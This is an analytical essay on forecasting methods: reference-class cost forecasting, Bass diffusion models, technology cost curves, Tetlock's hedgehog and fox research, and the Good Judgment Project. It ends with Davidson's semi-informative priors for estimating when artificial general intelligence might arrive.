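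Cost overruns are also easy to compare between projects of very different sizes, such as a motorway and a bicycle path, because they can be expressed as percentages. These percentages are comparable only if they are measured from the same stage of planning. According to *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, the most common mistake is to apply overruns measured from the signing of contracts to the earlier decision to build, which makes the uplift much too small.

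The process that produces cost overruns has also been stable. Flyvbjerg found that final costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20 percent for roads, and that cost forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years. This stability makes old projects a good guide to new ones. Flyvbjerg attributed the errors to optimism and to promoters who deliberately understate costs to win funding. Adding an uplift to the forecast can correct for either, even if planners don't know which one caused the error.

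Using the method could disturb this stability, because a promoter who knows that the government will add 32 percent to an estimate can submit a lower one. Flyvbjerg also acknowledged the opposite danger, that contractors spend a reserve because it is there, and recommended tight contracts and penalties for inaccurate forecasts.

The last step, comparing the new project with the class, can bring optimism back in. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) starts by assuming that a project will do no better or worse than similar past ones, and allows adjustments only on strong evidence that it will do better or worse.

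Flyvbjerg expected the method to help most with projects that use familiar technology but are new to their planners. A city building its first tram line, for example, can learn from other cities. He conceded that choosing a reference class is harder for a new technology, and that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent.

McKinsey Quarterly claims more confidently that a reference class exists even for groundbreaking innovations. Its example is the music company EMI, which developed a CT scanner in the 1970s, spent about five years bringing it to market, and left the business at a loss after better-established competitors overtook it. McKinsey Quarterly argues that a reference class would have let EMI predict its chances and plan better, but it doesn't say which cases belong in the class or what forecast they would have produced.

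## Records of forecasting how new technologies spread and get cheaper

When EMI developed its CT scanner, it would have helped to know how many hospitals would buy one, and how soon. Marketing researchers often approach such questions with a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. Bass assumed that people buy a new product for two reasons. Some respond to advertising or news reports, whatever other people do. Others buy because people around them already have. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of the model and its descendants, give the basic equation:

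dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

Here *F* is the fraction of eventual buyers who have bought by time *t*, so dF/dt is the rate at which new buyers appear. The first bracket is the fraction who haven't bought yet, and the second is the rate at which they buy. The *coefficient of innovation*, *p*, is this second rate when nobody has bought yet. The *coefficient of imitation*, *q*, measures how much this rate rises as more people buy.

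At launch *F* is zero, so sales depend on *p* alone. If *q* is larger than *p*, sales then speed up as people imitate earlier buyers and slow down when few potential buyers remain, so a graph of total sales is S-shaped. Annual sales peak just before half of the eventual buyers have bought, at time ln(q/p)/(p + q). If *p* is larger than *q*, sales are highest at launch and then fall. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn note in *The Bass Model* that blockbuster films follow this pattern. To turn the fractions into units sold, the forecaster multiplies them by *m*, the total number of eventual buyers.

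Before launch, a company has no sales data from which to estimate *m*, *p* and *q*. It can try to estimate *m* from surveys or from the number of households, but *p* and *q* describe how fast people will buy, so forecasters usually borrow them from earlier products. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien found that even after launch, estimates of all three numbers shift systematically as more years of sales come in, by enough to make long-term forecasts problematic.

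### Two precedents, two peaks

Suppose a company expects to sell a new device to a million households. One manager thinks it will spread like an earlier product with *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.40. Another thinks it will spread like one with *p* = 0.005 and *q* = 0.20. *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch* (Albers, 2004) includes both pairs among its example curves.

| Parameters borrowed from | Sales peak after | Sales rate at the peak, per year | Households reached after five years |
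|---|---|---|---|
| First precedent | 6 years | 116,000 | 35% |
| Second precedent | 18 years | 53,000 | 4% |
| Average of the two | 9 years | 84,000 | 18% |

The managers agree on the total number of buyers, but a factory built for the first forecast would sit mostly idle for years if the second forecast were right.

The forecast from averaging the two precedents depends on what is averaged. Averaging *p* and *q* gives a sales peak after 9 years, while averaging the peak times gives 12. Albers objected to averaging the parameters because the estimates of *p*, *q* and *m* for any one product depend on each other, so the averages may be incompatible. He proposed taking features of the sales curve from precedents, such as the year of the peak, and calculating *p* and *q* from them.

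A forecaster with no precedent in mind can start from a general average. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, combined 213 applications from 15 articles. According to Albers, the average values were 0.03 for *p* and 0.38 for *q*, which means new adoptions peak a little over six years after launch. Several researchers had used the same data, so the 213 applications contain less information than 213 independent ones would. Sultan and colleagues also gave a method, a form of partial pooling, for combining these results with data on a new product as the data arrive.

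### One similar product or several?

The best-known success for a single precedent is a forecast of subscriptions to DIRECTV, a satellite television service. In 1992, two years before the service started, researchers asked managers whether subscriptions would grow more like colour television sales in the 1960s or cable subscriptions in the 1980s. The managers chose cable. Bass and his colleagues combined the parameters of cable's growth with a survey of what consumers said they would buy, and in *DIRECTV* they judged the forecast "quite good" for 1994 to 1999. One forecast checked against five years of data can't show how often managers pick the right precedent.

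*The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) reports a much larger test with American sales records. The researchers used 23 products launched before 1995, such as fax machines and camcorders, to forecast 21 later ones, such as digital cameras and smartphones. They fitted the Bass model to each older product using only sales up to 1995, then tried several ways of applying the resulting *p* and *q* to the later products. To find close precedents, they compared products on 13 features, including whether they were portable, whether a small business would find them useful, and how many days someone on an average income would have to work to buy one.

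The table gives the average size of the error in a year's forecast, as a percentage of the product's average annual sales.

| Source of *p* and *q* | Average error |
|---|---|
| All 23 older products, averaged | 53.3% |
| Five closest, averaged | 53.4% |
| Formula fitted to the products' features | 53.8% |
| Three closest, with most weight on the closest | 59.4% |
| Closest product | 64.9% |
| Published average for nine consumer electronics products | 69.0% |
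| One product picked at random | 69.3% |
| Published average for 13 consumer electronics products | 103.1% |

Using several products was clearly better than using one, and most of the gain came from the first five or six. Choosing similar products brought little of the expected benefit. The closest product did only slightly better than one picked at random, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and there was no strong evidence that the five closest beat five random ones.

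Good single precedents may still have existed. If Goodwin and colleagues had known in advance which older product would best forecast each new one, the average error would have been 30.1 percent. For DVD players, the best precedent had an error of 16 percent and the one rated closest had an error of 113 percent. Part of that gap is luck, because the best of 23 forecasts will look good in hindsight even if nobody could have identified it beforehand. But the researchers also suspected that irrelevant features in their measure of similarity had outweighed the relevant ones. The formula in the third row used only features that had correlated with *p* or *q* among the older products, yet it did no better than the plain average of all 23.

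Knowing a product's broad category didn't help much either in forecasting how fast it would spread. Goodwin and colleagues examined published figures for 54 products in five groups, including farm equipment, medical equipment and consumer electronics. After allowing for launch date, market size and length of record, they found no significant difference in *p* or *q* between the groups.

In Green and Armstrong's experiment on conflicts, forecasting from the closest precedent worked better than pooling precedents, but their experts had only about two to pool for each forecast, while Goodwin and colleagues had 23.

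The products launched after 1995 had higher values of *q* than the older ones, and the formula underestimated *q* by an average of 0.26, a large error when a typical value is about 0.4. Goodwin and colleagues suggested that the internet had made word of mouth more powerful, or that prices were falling faster. Whatever the cause, every product on the older list came from before the rise in *q*, so averaging over more of them would not have removed the bias. More recent precedents would have less of this bias, but their shorter sales records make *p* and *q* harder to estimate.

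Real forecasts would probably have been worse than the table suggests, because Goodwin and colleagues took each new product's total market, *m*, from its own later sales, which no forecaster could have known. Albers gives an example of a company badly misjudging *m*. When mobile phones first appeared, T-Mobile thought that only business users would want them.

They also left out older products with fewer than five years of sales figures. This can exclude failures, because a failed product doesn't stay on sale long enough to leave a usable record. Lilien and colleagues warn that parameters borrowed from successful products produce favourable forecasts for any new product, and that little is known about how failed products sold. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the chance of failure separately.

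Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, reviewed the literature and concluded that, on balance, the evidence favours using several precedents rather than one. They also listed ways in which the S-shaped curve can fail. Really new household products are on the market for an average of ten years before sales take off, and many products go through a slump of several years after their first rapid growth. For radical innovations, they wrote, the chance of finding a precedent with a similar pattern may be so low that forecasting by analogy is inadvisable. If AI is as radical as many forecasters believe, that warning also applies to using electrification as a precedent for it.

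Some features of a product do help to predict its curve. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999) found in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* that products with a longer time between development and launch had a lower *p* and took longer to reach peak sales. Including this time in the model significantly improved forecasts early in a product's life.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

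Sales forecasts made before launch are usually single curves, and Goodwin and colleagues found in their review that researchers rarely give even a range around them. Researchers who forecast costs have been better at showing the uncertainty in their forecasts, because many technologies have long cost records. A forecaster can extrapolate a technology's own cost trend and use the records of other technologies to estimate how far such extrapolations tend to miss.

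Two rules are in common use. The first generalises the observation by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every two years. In this broader form, *Moore's law* is the claim that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The other rule, *Wright's law*, comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. It is the claim that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. In symbols, with *A*, *r* and *w* as constants fitted separately for each rule and technology, and *x* as cumulative production:

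Moore's law: cost = A e^(−rt)

Wright's law: cost = A x^(−w)

The two rules suggest different causes for falling costs. Under Moore's law, costs fall as time passes, whatever anyone does. People often interpret Wright's law as learning by doing, in which case a government could make a technology cheaper by buying more of it.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these and four other rules on 62 technologies, ranging from beer to computer memory, with records of 10 to 39 years. They used *hindcasting*, which means fitting a rule to the data available at some past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two overfitted the data. It matched past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the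 final comparison.

The two laws performed similarly because production of most of these technologies grew roughly exponentially. Suppose cost falls 20 percent with every doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production doubles every two years. Cost then falls 20 percent every two years, or about 10.6 percent a year, and Moore's law would describe the same steady decline. The records can be used to tell the laws apart only where production growth speeds up or slows down, so the question about government purchases remains largely open even though both laws forecast well.

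Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws' forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts, so averaging them would remove little of the error.

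### A trend from one technology, error bars from many

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, kept each technology's own trend and used the reference class to judge how much to trust trends of this kind. Partial pooling would instead have moved each trend towards the class average, which would not be sensible because rates of improvement differ too much. In their data, transistor costs fell by about 39 percent a year and milk costs by about 2 percent.

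They treated the logarithm of cost as a *random walk with drift*. Each year it changes by the technology's average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* past yearly changes (here *m* is a number of years, not a number of buyers) and forecasts τ years ahead, then:

expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

*K* is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock. In the last bracket, the τ term comes from future shocks and the τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the trend. The middle fraction accounts for estimating *K* from limited data, and is close to 1 unless *m* is small.

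Suppose a hypothetical technology has 20 recorded changes in cost, and its log cost falls by an average of 0.10 a year, with shocks of 0.15. The central forecast for ten years ahead is 37 percent of today's cost, with a range of 20 to 68 percent for a typical error in either direction. For twenty years ahead, the central forecast is 14 percent, with a range of 5 to 37 percent. By then, half of the uncertainty comes from error in estimating the trend.

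A single record of 15 or 20 years is much too short to test whether this formula correctly predicts the size of forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond made hindcasts for 53 technologies, including 6,391 hindcasts with horizons of up to twenty years, and divided each error by the size expected for that technology and horizon. Once they allowed for correlation between shocks in neighbouring years, the rescaled errors from all the technologies followed roughly the same distribution. They cite this agreement to justify using the experience of other technologies to put error bars on forecasts for any one of them.

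They applied the method to solar panels, which cost $256 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation. They estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. An analogy with nuclear power, which became commercial at about the same time, would have suggested rising costs, since the cost of nuclear electricity had risen by a factor of two or three.

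The class has two weaknesses as a source of error bars. About three quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and the chemical records stop at about the same time because they come from a book published in 1972. Shared economic conditions could have affected many of them at once, so the number of independent cases is smaller than 53. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. That is reasonable for studying technologies that improve, but someone forecasting early in a technology's life doesn't yet know whether it will improve.

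Fast-improving technologies also had larger shocks, so cost forecasts need wider error bars for a technology whose costs have been falling unusually quickly than for a slow-improving one.

### Experts against extrapolation

Experts can account for things that a cost series leaves out, such as a coming shortage or a new manufacturing process, but they can also share a mistake. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States, which were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Farmer and Lafond still recommend using expert opinion alongside statistical methods.

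Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert and model-based cost forecasts for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They took the experts' ranges from earlier surveys, generated the other forecasts from statistical models using past data, and checked both against costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their central forecasts were closer to it. But nearly all the forecasts of both kinds underestimated progress, which Meng and colleagues attributed to policy and market changes across the energy sector.

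The comparison favours extrapolation over expert judgment for technologies with good cost records, although it covers only six technologies from one sector. The shared pessimism resembles what happened with consumer electronics after 1995. In both cases, conditions changed for a whole group of technologies at once, and the earlier record did not include the change.

### Scoring old predictions

Hindcasts measure how well a rule would have worked, but they don't show how well people forecast technology decades ahead. They also cover only quantities that someone recorded year after year. Another approach is to collect old predictions and count how many came true. The grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy looked for such evidence on forecasts of ten years or more, and its *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* explains why it learned so little.

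Most arguments about whether long-range forecasting works rely on anecdotes. Supporters list predictions that look prescient, and skeptics list embarrassing failures. Neither list shows how often forecasts succeed, just as histories of wars that began with a bad analogy don't show how often analogies succeed.

Vague wording makes some forecasts in systematic collections hard to score. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in operation between 1971 and 1991. The internet could make this true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another from the same year was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a chess computer would count, or a program that does well only on IQ tests.

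Even a precisely worded forecast can't be checked without the right records. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

Even a reliable count of hits would be hard to interpret, because forecasters seldom said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions came true half the time was well calibrated if they had been 50 percent confident in each, but far too confident if they had been 90 percent confident. A high hit rate can also come from easy questions, such as whether the world's population will still be above five billion in ten years. Judging skill therefore requires a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people made at the same time, and old forecasting exercises rarely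 included one.

Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study in the hope of doing better. The researchers, who had already published a large retrospective analysis, planned to collect at least 400 checkable long-range forecasts, and published their sources and the evidence for each judgment. But they treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, with some strange results. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that three deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The researchers marked it as wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2 percent of Canadian women of working age would be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5 percent, but the researchers counted the forecast as a failure because employment had reached 55 percent in 1985, too early under their rule.

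Some forecasts did not predict when something would happen, such as the forecast that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. The study gave many of these a timing error of zero, then compared the overall success rate with that of randomly chosen dates. This comparison can make forecasters look more skilful than they were. Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from the study, but thought other researchers could reassess the same forecasts using a different method.

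## Hedgehogs and foxes in political forecasting

Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, avoided many of these scoring problems by collecting the forecasts himself. Starting in the 1980s, he asked experts for probabilities of outcomes that he could check later and compared their scores with those of simple statistical rules. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) became famous for the finding that experts who explain the world with a single big idea forecast worse than experts who draw on many small ones. Relying on a single historical precedent is a different habit, which Tetlock's questionnaire did not cover, although people sometimes cite the finding as evidence against it.

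By 2003 Tetlock had collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on politics and economics (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). The basic question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's book). The expert rated each outcome's likelihood from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. Some questions covered events up to five years after 1988. Questions included whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would oust Mikhail Gorbachev (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*).

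Tetlock scored two qualities. Forecasters have good *calibration* if the events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. They have good *discrimination* if they give different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. Both are part of the Brier score:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + variability

Calculating calibration error and discrimination requires grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and *p*, the share of all events that happened. Variability is *p*(1 − *p*), which depends only on the events.

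Suppose 30 of 100 events happen, 5 of them among the first 50 and 25 among the rest (the numbers are invented).

| Forecast for the first 50 events | Forecast for the rest | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 0% | 80% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The forecaster in the last row separates the two groups as well as the one above, but loses the whole benefit through overconfidence.

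### Experts against simple rules

Tetlock's experts barely outperformed well-informed non-experts, and often did worse than someone who gave all three outcomes equal chances. The table shows figures from the book as reported in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*. The figures are scores on a combined measure, where higher is better and the experts as a whole scored 0.00.

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
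|---|---|
| Base rates from the recent past, two versions | −0.045 and −0.025 |
| Hedgehogs (experts with one big idea) | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Base rates from the forecast period itself | 0.00 |
| Foxes (experts with many small ideas) | 0.015 |
| Extrapolation of each case's own trend, two versions | 0.025 and 0.035 |
| Formal statistical models | 0.07 |

The formal models predicted each quantity from past data. They explained 47 percent of the variation in outcomes on average, compared with 20 percent for the best foxes and less than 7 percent for the worst hedgehogs.

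Base rates from the recent past scored no better than the hedgehogs, and one version scored worse, which weakens the common reading of the book as support for the outside view. The base rates that matched the experts used frequencies from the period being forecast, which nobody could have known in advance. The gap between these two sets of base rates suggests that the frequencies changed during the study. Trend extrapolation scored much better than base rates.

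### The hedgehog and fox scale

Tetlock looked for traits that distinguished the experts who forecast better. Education, years of experience, access to classified information and left-right politics made no significant difference. Better-known experts did slightly worse. Thinking style correlated most strongly with performance. Tetlock described it in terms of hedgehogs and foxes, an image the philosopher Isaiah Berlin took from an ancient Greek poet. In the book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, he says hedgehogs "know one big thing" and work within one tradition, while foxes know many little things, borrow from several traditions and accept contradictions.

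He placed people on the scale by asking for their reactions to 13 statements and weighting the answers by *factor analysis*, which finds answers that tend to go together. Overcoming Bias' *Quiz* lists the statements with the weights converted to points. The largest weight, 7 points, is for whether people call themselves a fox or a hedgehog. Disliking questions that have many possible answers counts 6 points towards hedgehog, and thinking that we are close to finding simple explanations of politics counts 5. Being eager to hear a different opinion after making up one's mind counts 5 points towards fox.

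Foxes forecast better in their own fields than in fields they knew less about, but hedgehogs forecast worse. Hedgehogs with extreme political views did far worse than moderate ones. LeCompte adds, in a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, that hedgehogs predicted too much change. Their disadvantage was greatest on long-term forecasts, according to the Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of a talk by Tetlock.

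Foxes had weaknesses too. When Tetlock had experts consider a range of scenarios before forecasting, hedgehogs dismissed those that didn't fit their theories and their scores stayed the same, while foxes took more of the scenarios seriously and their scores fell. Tschoegl and Armstrong note that he also pushed more foxes than hedgehogs into giving probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent.

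### One theory, one precedent and refusing to revise

The hedgehog-fox scale mainly measures a preference for one big theory. It also measures decisiveness and dislike of ambiguity, so hedgehogs could have low forecasting scores partly because they hold their theories too confidently.

There is also some evidence about refusing to revise beliefs. Some of the statements concern openness to other views, and Tetlock separately studied how experts responded to contrary evidence. He found that foxes came closer than hedgehogs to revising their beliefs as probability theory requires. Experts whose forecasts failed could defend them in several ways, such as by saying that the predicted event had almost happened or was still to come.

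None of the 13 statements is about whether a person forecasts from one precedent. A hedgehog can support a single theory of revolutions with dozens of past revolutions, and a fox can start from one revolution, notice where the present case differs and change their mind as news arrives. Green and Armstrong's experiment on conflicts, in which using the closest precedent did somewhat better than pooling a few, is much more direct evidence about precedents than Tetlock's scores.

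Someone can also rely on a single theory without being a hedgehog in Tetlock's sense. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita collects facts from experts on a region and uses game theory to predict what the decision makers will do. In *Judging Judgment* (2010), he argued that some formal models had outperformed both experts and rival models.

Bueno de Mesquita later made a similar case for game theory in an online debate. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner replied in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011). They wanted a neutral referee to compare his method with the average forecast of the same experts, since averages often beat most of the individual forecasts they combine.

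### When bold calls pay

Gardner and Tetlock granted that hedgehogs make a disproportionate share of the spectacular correct predictions. When an economy collapses unexpectedly, some hedgehog has usually predicted it. But hedgehogs also have a high rate of false alarms, and Gardner and Tetlock said that whether the correct predictions justify the false alarms is a value judgment.

Suppose 10 of 100 possible upheavals happen (the numbers are again invented). A cautious forecaster gives each a 5 percent chance, so warns of none, and has a Brier score of 0.093. A bold forecaster gives an 80 percent chance to 20 of them, including 8 of the 10 that happen, and 5 percent to the rest. The bold forecaster's score is 0.100, slightly worse, because of the 12 false alarms. But if preparing for an upheaval costs $1 million and being caught unprepared costs $10 million, acting on the bold forecaster's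 20 warnings costs $20 million and saves $80 million.

Tschoegl and Armstrong defend hedgehogs on related grounds. Tschoegl worked as an economist in Tokyo, where his clients consulted several forecasters to learn both the most likely outcome and the range of possible ones. He suggests talking to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, then using the average and spread of their six forecasts. This should introduce little bias, because in Tetlock's data the average hedgehog forecast was close to the average fox forecast.

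The economist John Cochrane offered another defence of hedgehogs, that they are good at conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if a government adopts a certain policy. Gardner and Tetlock doubted this but agreed that it was worth testing. Testing it is difficult because governments rarely adopt exactly the policy the forecaster had in mind, so a forecaster who turns out wrong can blame the difference.

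### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a forecasting tournament between five university-based groups. Tetlock, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and their colleagues entered as the Good Judgment Project and won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, in which volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree forecast the answers to 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

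The project randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training and to work alone or in teams. Probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people to consider reference classes, average several estimates, extrapolate trends and watch for errors such as overconfidence. Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures and to use decision trees.

After the first year, the project put the top 2 percent of forecasters, 60 people it called superforecasters, into five elite teams. Their scores didn't fall back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if the forecasters had just been lucky. The next table gives second-year Brier scores for questions open at least a month. The project used the doubled scale, on which always answering 50 percent scores 0.5.

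| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last. The superforecasters had both proven skill and skilled teammates, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) also credits the project's success to better formulas for combining forecasts.

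### Did comparison classes help?

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tracked the effects of the training over four years. Among people working alone, those with probability training had Brier scores 10, 12, 6 and 7 percent better than the untrained group in successive years. That is a good result for less than an hour of training, and because people were assigned to it at random, the training probably caused the improvement.

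The improvement is much harder to attribute to the part of the training about reference classes, which the project called comparison classes. Scenario training, which focused on causes and possible futures, improved scores by 11 percent in the first year, about the same as probability training. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found probability training more effective that year, but they included people in teams and used a different sample. Trained people also updated their forecasts more often in every year, which accounted for part of the gain in some years.

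In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to tick which of ten principles they had used to explain each forecast. Forecasts that cited comparison classes had an average standardized error score of 0.17, the best of any principle, compared with 0.37 for forecasts that cited none. Lower scores are better, and they adjust for the difficulty of each question. Forecasts that cited mathematical models averaged 0.26, and those that cited knowledge of the powerful people involved averaged 0.36.

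These forecasters chose which principles to use, and better forecasters may have chosen comparison classes more often. The score for "post-mortem analysis" was 1.04, by far the worst, probably because people conduct post-mortems after a bad forecast. Only 580 of the 6,714 explanations cited comparison classes. To measure the effect of comparison classes, researchers would have to teach that principle alone to a randomly chosen group.

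Chang and colleagues illustrate the principle with the belief, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 4 percent of countries had nuclear weapons, 13 percent had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and 17 percent of Middle Eastern countries did. They argue that analysts should have hesitated to be nearly certain when these figures were so low. That seems right, but Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and the figure might have been much higher among countries with such a history.

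### Criticisms of the record

The hedgehog-fox measure predicted accuracy poorly in the later tournament. Mellers, Stone and colleagues analysed 743 people who had forecast in both years and found a correlation of only 0.09 between being more hedgehog-like and having worse scores, which explains less than 1 percent of the variation. They reported that only one of their three measures of thinking style predicted accuracy significantly: actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to reason against one's own beliefs. Its correlation was hardly stronger, at 0.10 in size, and Chang and colleagues found no significant effect of it in any of their four years.

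Differences between the studies might explain why the effect shrank. The volunteers were already unusually open-minded, averaging 5.91 on a seven-point scale, which leaves less variation to correlate with accuracy, and they were not professional pundits with a theory to defend. The measure also differed. The article describes a single question with five possible answers, but feedback that the Good Judgment Project gave a participant describes a scale with several items. Even so, anyone choosing forecasters today would learn little from asking whether they are foxes.

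Their behaviour was more informative. People who updated more often tended to have lower (better) error scores, with a correlation of −0.49. When Mellers and colleagues scored only people's first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared, so frequent updaters probably did better because they used later news, not because they started with better judgment. This is some of the best evidence that failing to revise makes forecasts less accurate. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that in a later tournament, intelligence tests helped to identify good forecasters at the start, but past accuracy became the better guide as results came in.

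Another criticism is that the forecasting horizons were short. Questions in the first two years of the Good Judgment Project stayed open for a little over three months on average, and the questions that Himmelstein and colleagues studied stayed open for 68 days. Tetlock's earlier study included longer-range forecasts and found that hedgehogs did worst on them, but even in that study five years counted as long-range.

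Critics can also object that many tournament questions ask whether something dramatic will happen by a certain date. If the answer is usually no, people can score well by expecting little change. The volunteers' average Brier score of 0.30 was much better than the 0.53 they would have got by giving every outcome equal chances, but a rule that always predicted no change would be harder to beat. Trained and untrained people faced the same pool of questions, so the training did help on these questions, though possibly by teaching people to expect less change. The objection is weaker against the earlier study, where recent base rates predicted poorly, which suggests that a good deal was changing.

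### Forecasting a new technology

Mellers, Stone and colleagues say that developing a skill requires an environment stable enough to learn from and plenty of practice. Over two years, their volunteers forecast an average of 121 questions each and saw their scores as questions closed. Nobody can practise forecasting technological revolutions this way. General habits such as revising forecasts in response to news and avoiding overconfidence should still help with AI, especially on questions about the next few months.

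Hedgehogs' poor record on long-range forecasts is a reason to distrust great confidence based on one theory when forecasting decades ahead. This applies equally to a theory that AI must transform the economy and to a theory that new technologies never do so quickly. But the two productivity forecasters can't use that record to decide whether AI belongs with electric power or with the other 199 technologies. Asking which of them is more fox-like wouldn't help either, since the difference in accuracy between the styles was small even on familiar political questions.

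Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) suggest that when no reference class exists, people can still state how strongly they believe something, given the evidence, and revise that belief by the rules of probability. This gives a forecaster of AI a consistent way to use new evidence, but it doesn't supply the starting probability. Judging whether superforecasters choose better starting probabilities for AI than other people do requires looking at their record on AI itself.

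## Placing AI among past technologies and economic transitions

One way to get a starting probability for a new technology is to look at how long people took to develop earlier ones. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did this for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He imagined a person who goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field of AI. Each year this person hears how much effort researchers have put in and that they haven't yet built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

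### Counting years of failure

Davidson started from Laplace's *rule of succession*. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and assumes, before the first trial, that every value of that chance is equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). After 64 failed years, the chance is 1/66 for the next year and about 20 percent for the 16 years to 2036.

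He rejected this answer because of what the rule implies about 1956. Before any failures, it gives a 50 percent chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never go that fast. In Davidson's version, the forecaster chooses the chance of success in the first year, 1/N. After *n* failures, the chance for the next year is:

1/(N + n/v)

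The number *v* controls how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. With a small *v*, each failure lowers the chance a lot. Davidson thought values between 0.5 and 1 were reasonable and mostly used 1.

His central choice for *N* was 300. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/364, so the chance of another failure is 363/364. For the year after that it is 364/365, and so on up to 378/379 for the sixteenth year. The product of these sixteen fractions simplifies to 363/379, or 95.8 percent, which leaves a 4.2 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

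To choose *N*, Davidson used four reference classes. The last column of the table applies his rule to each.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | At least 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% |
| Transformative technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 8.9% |
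| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6.4% |

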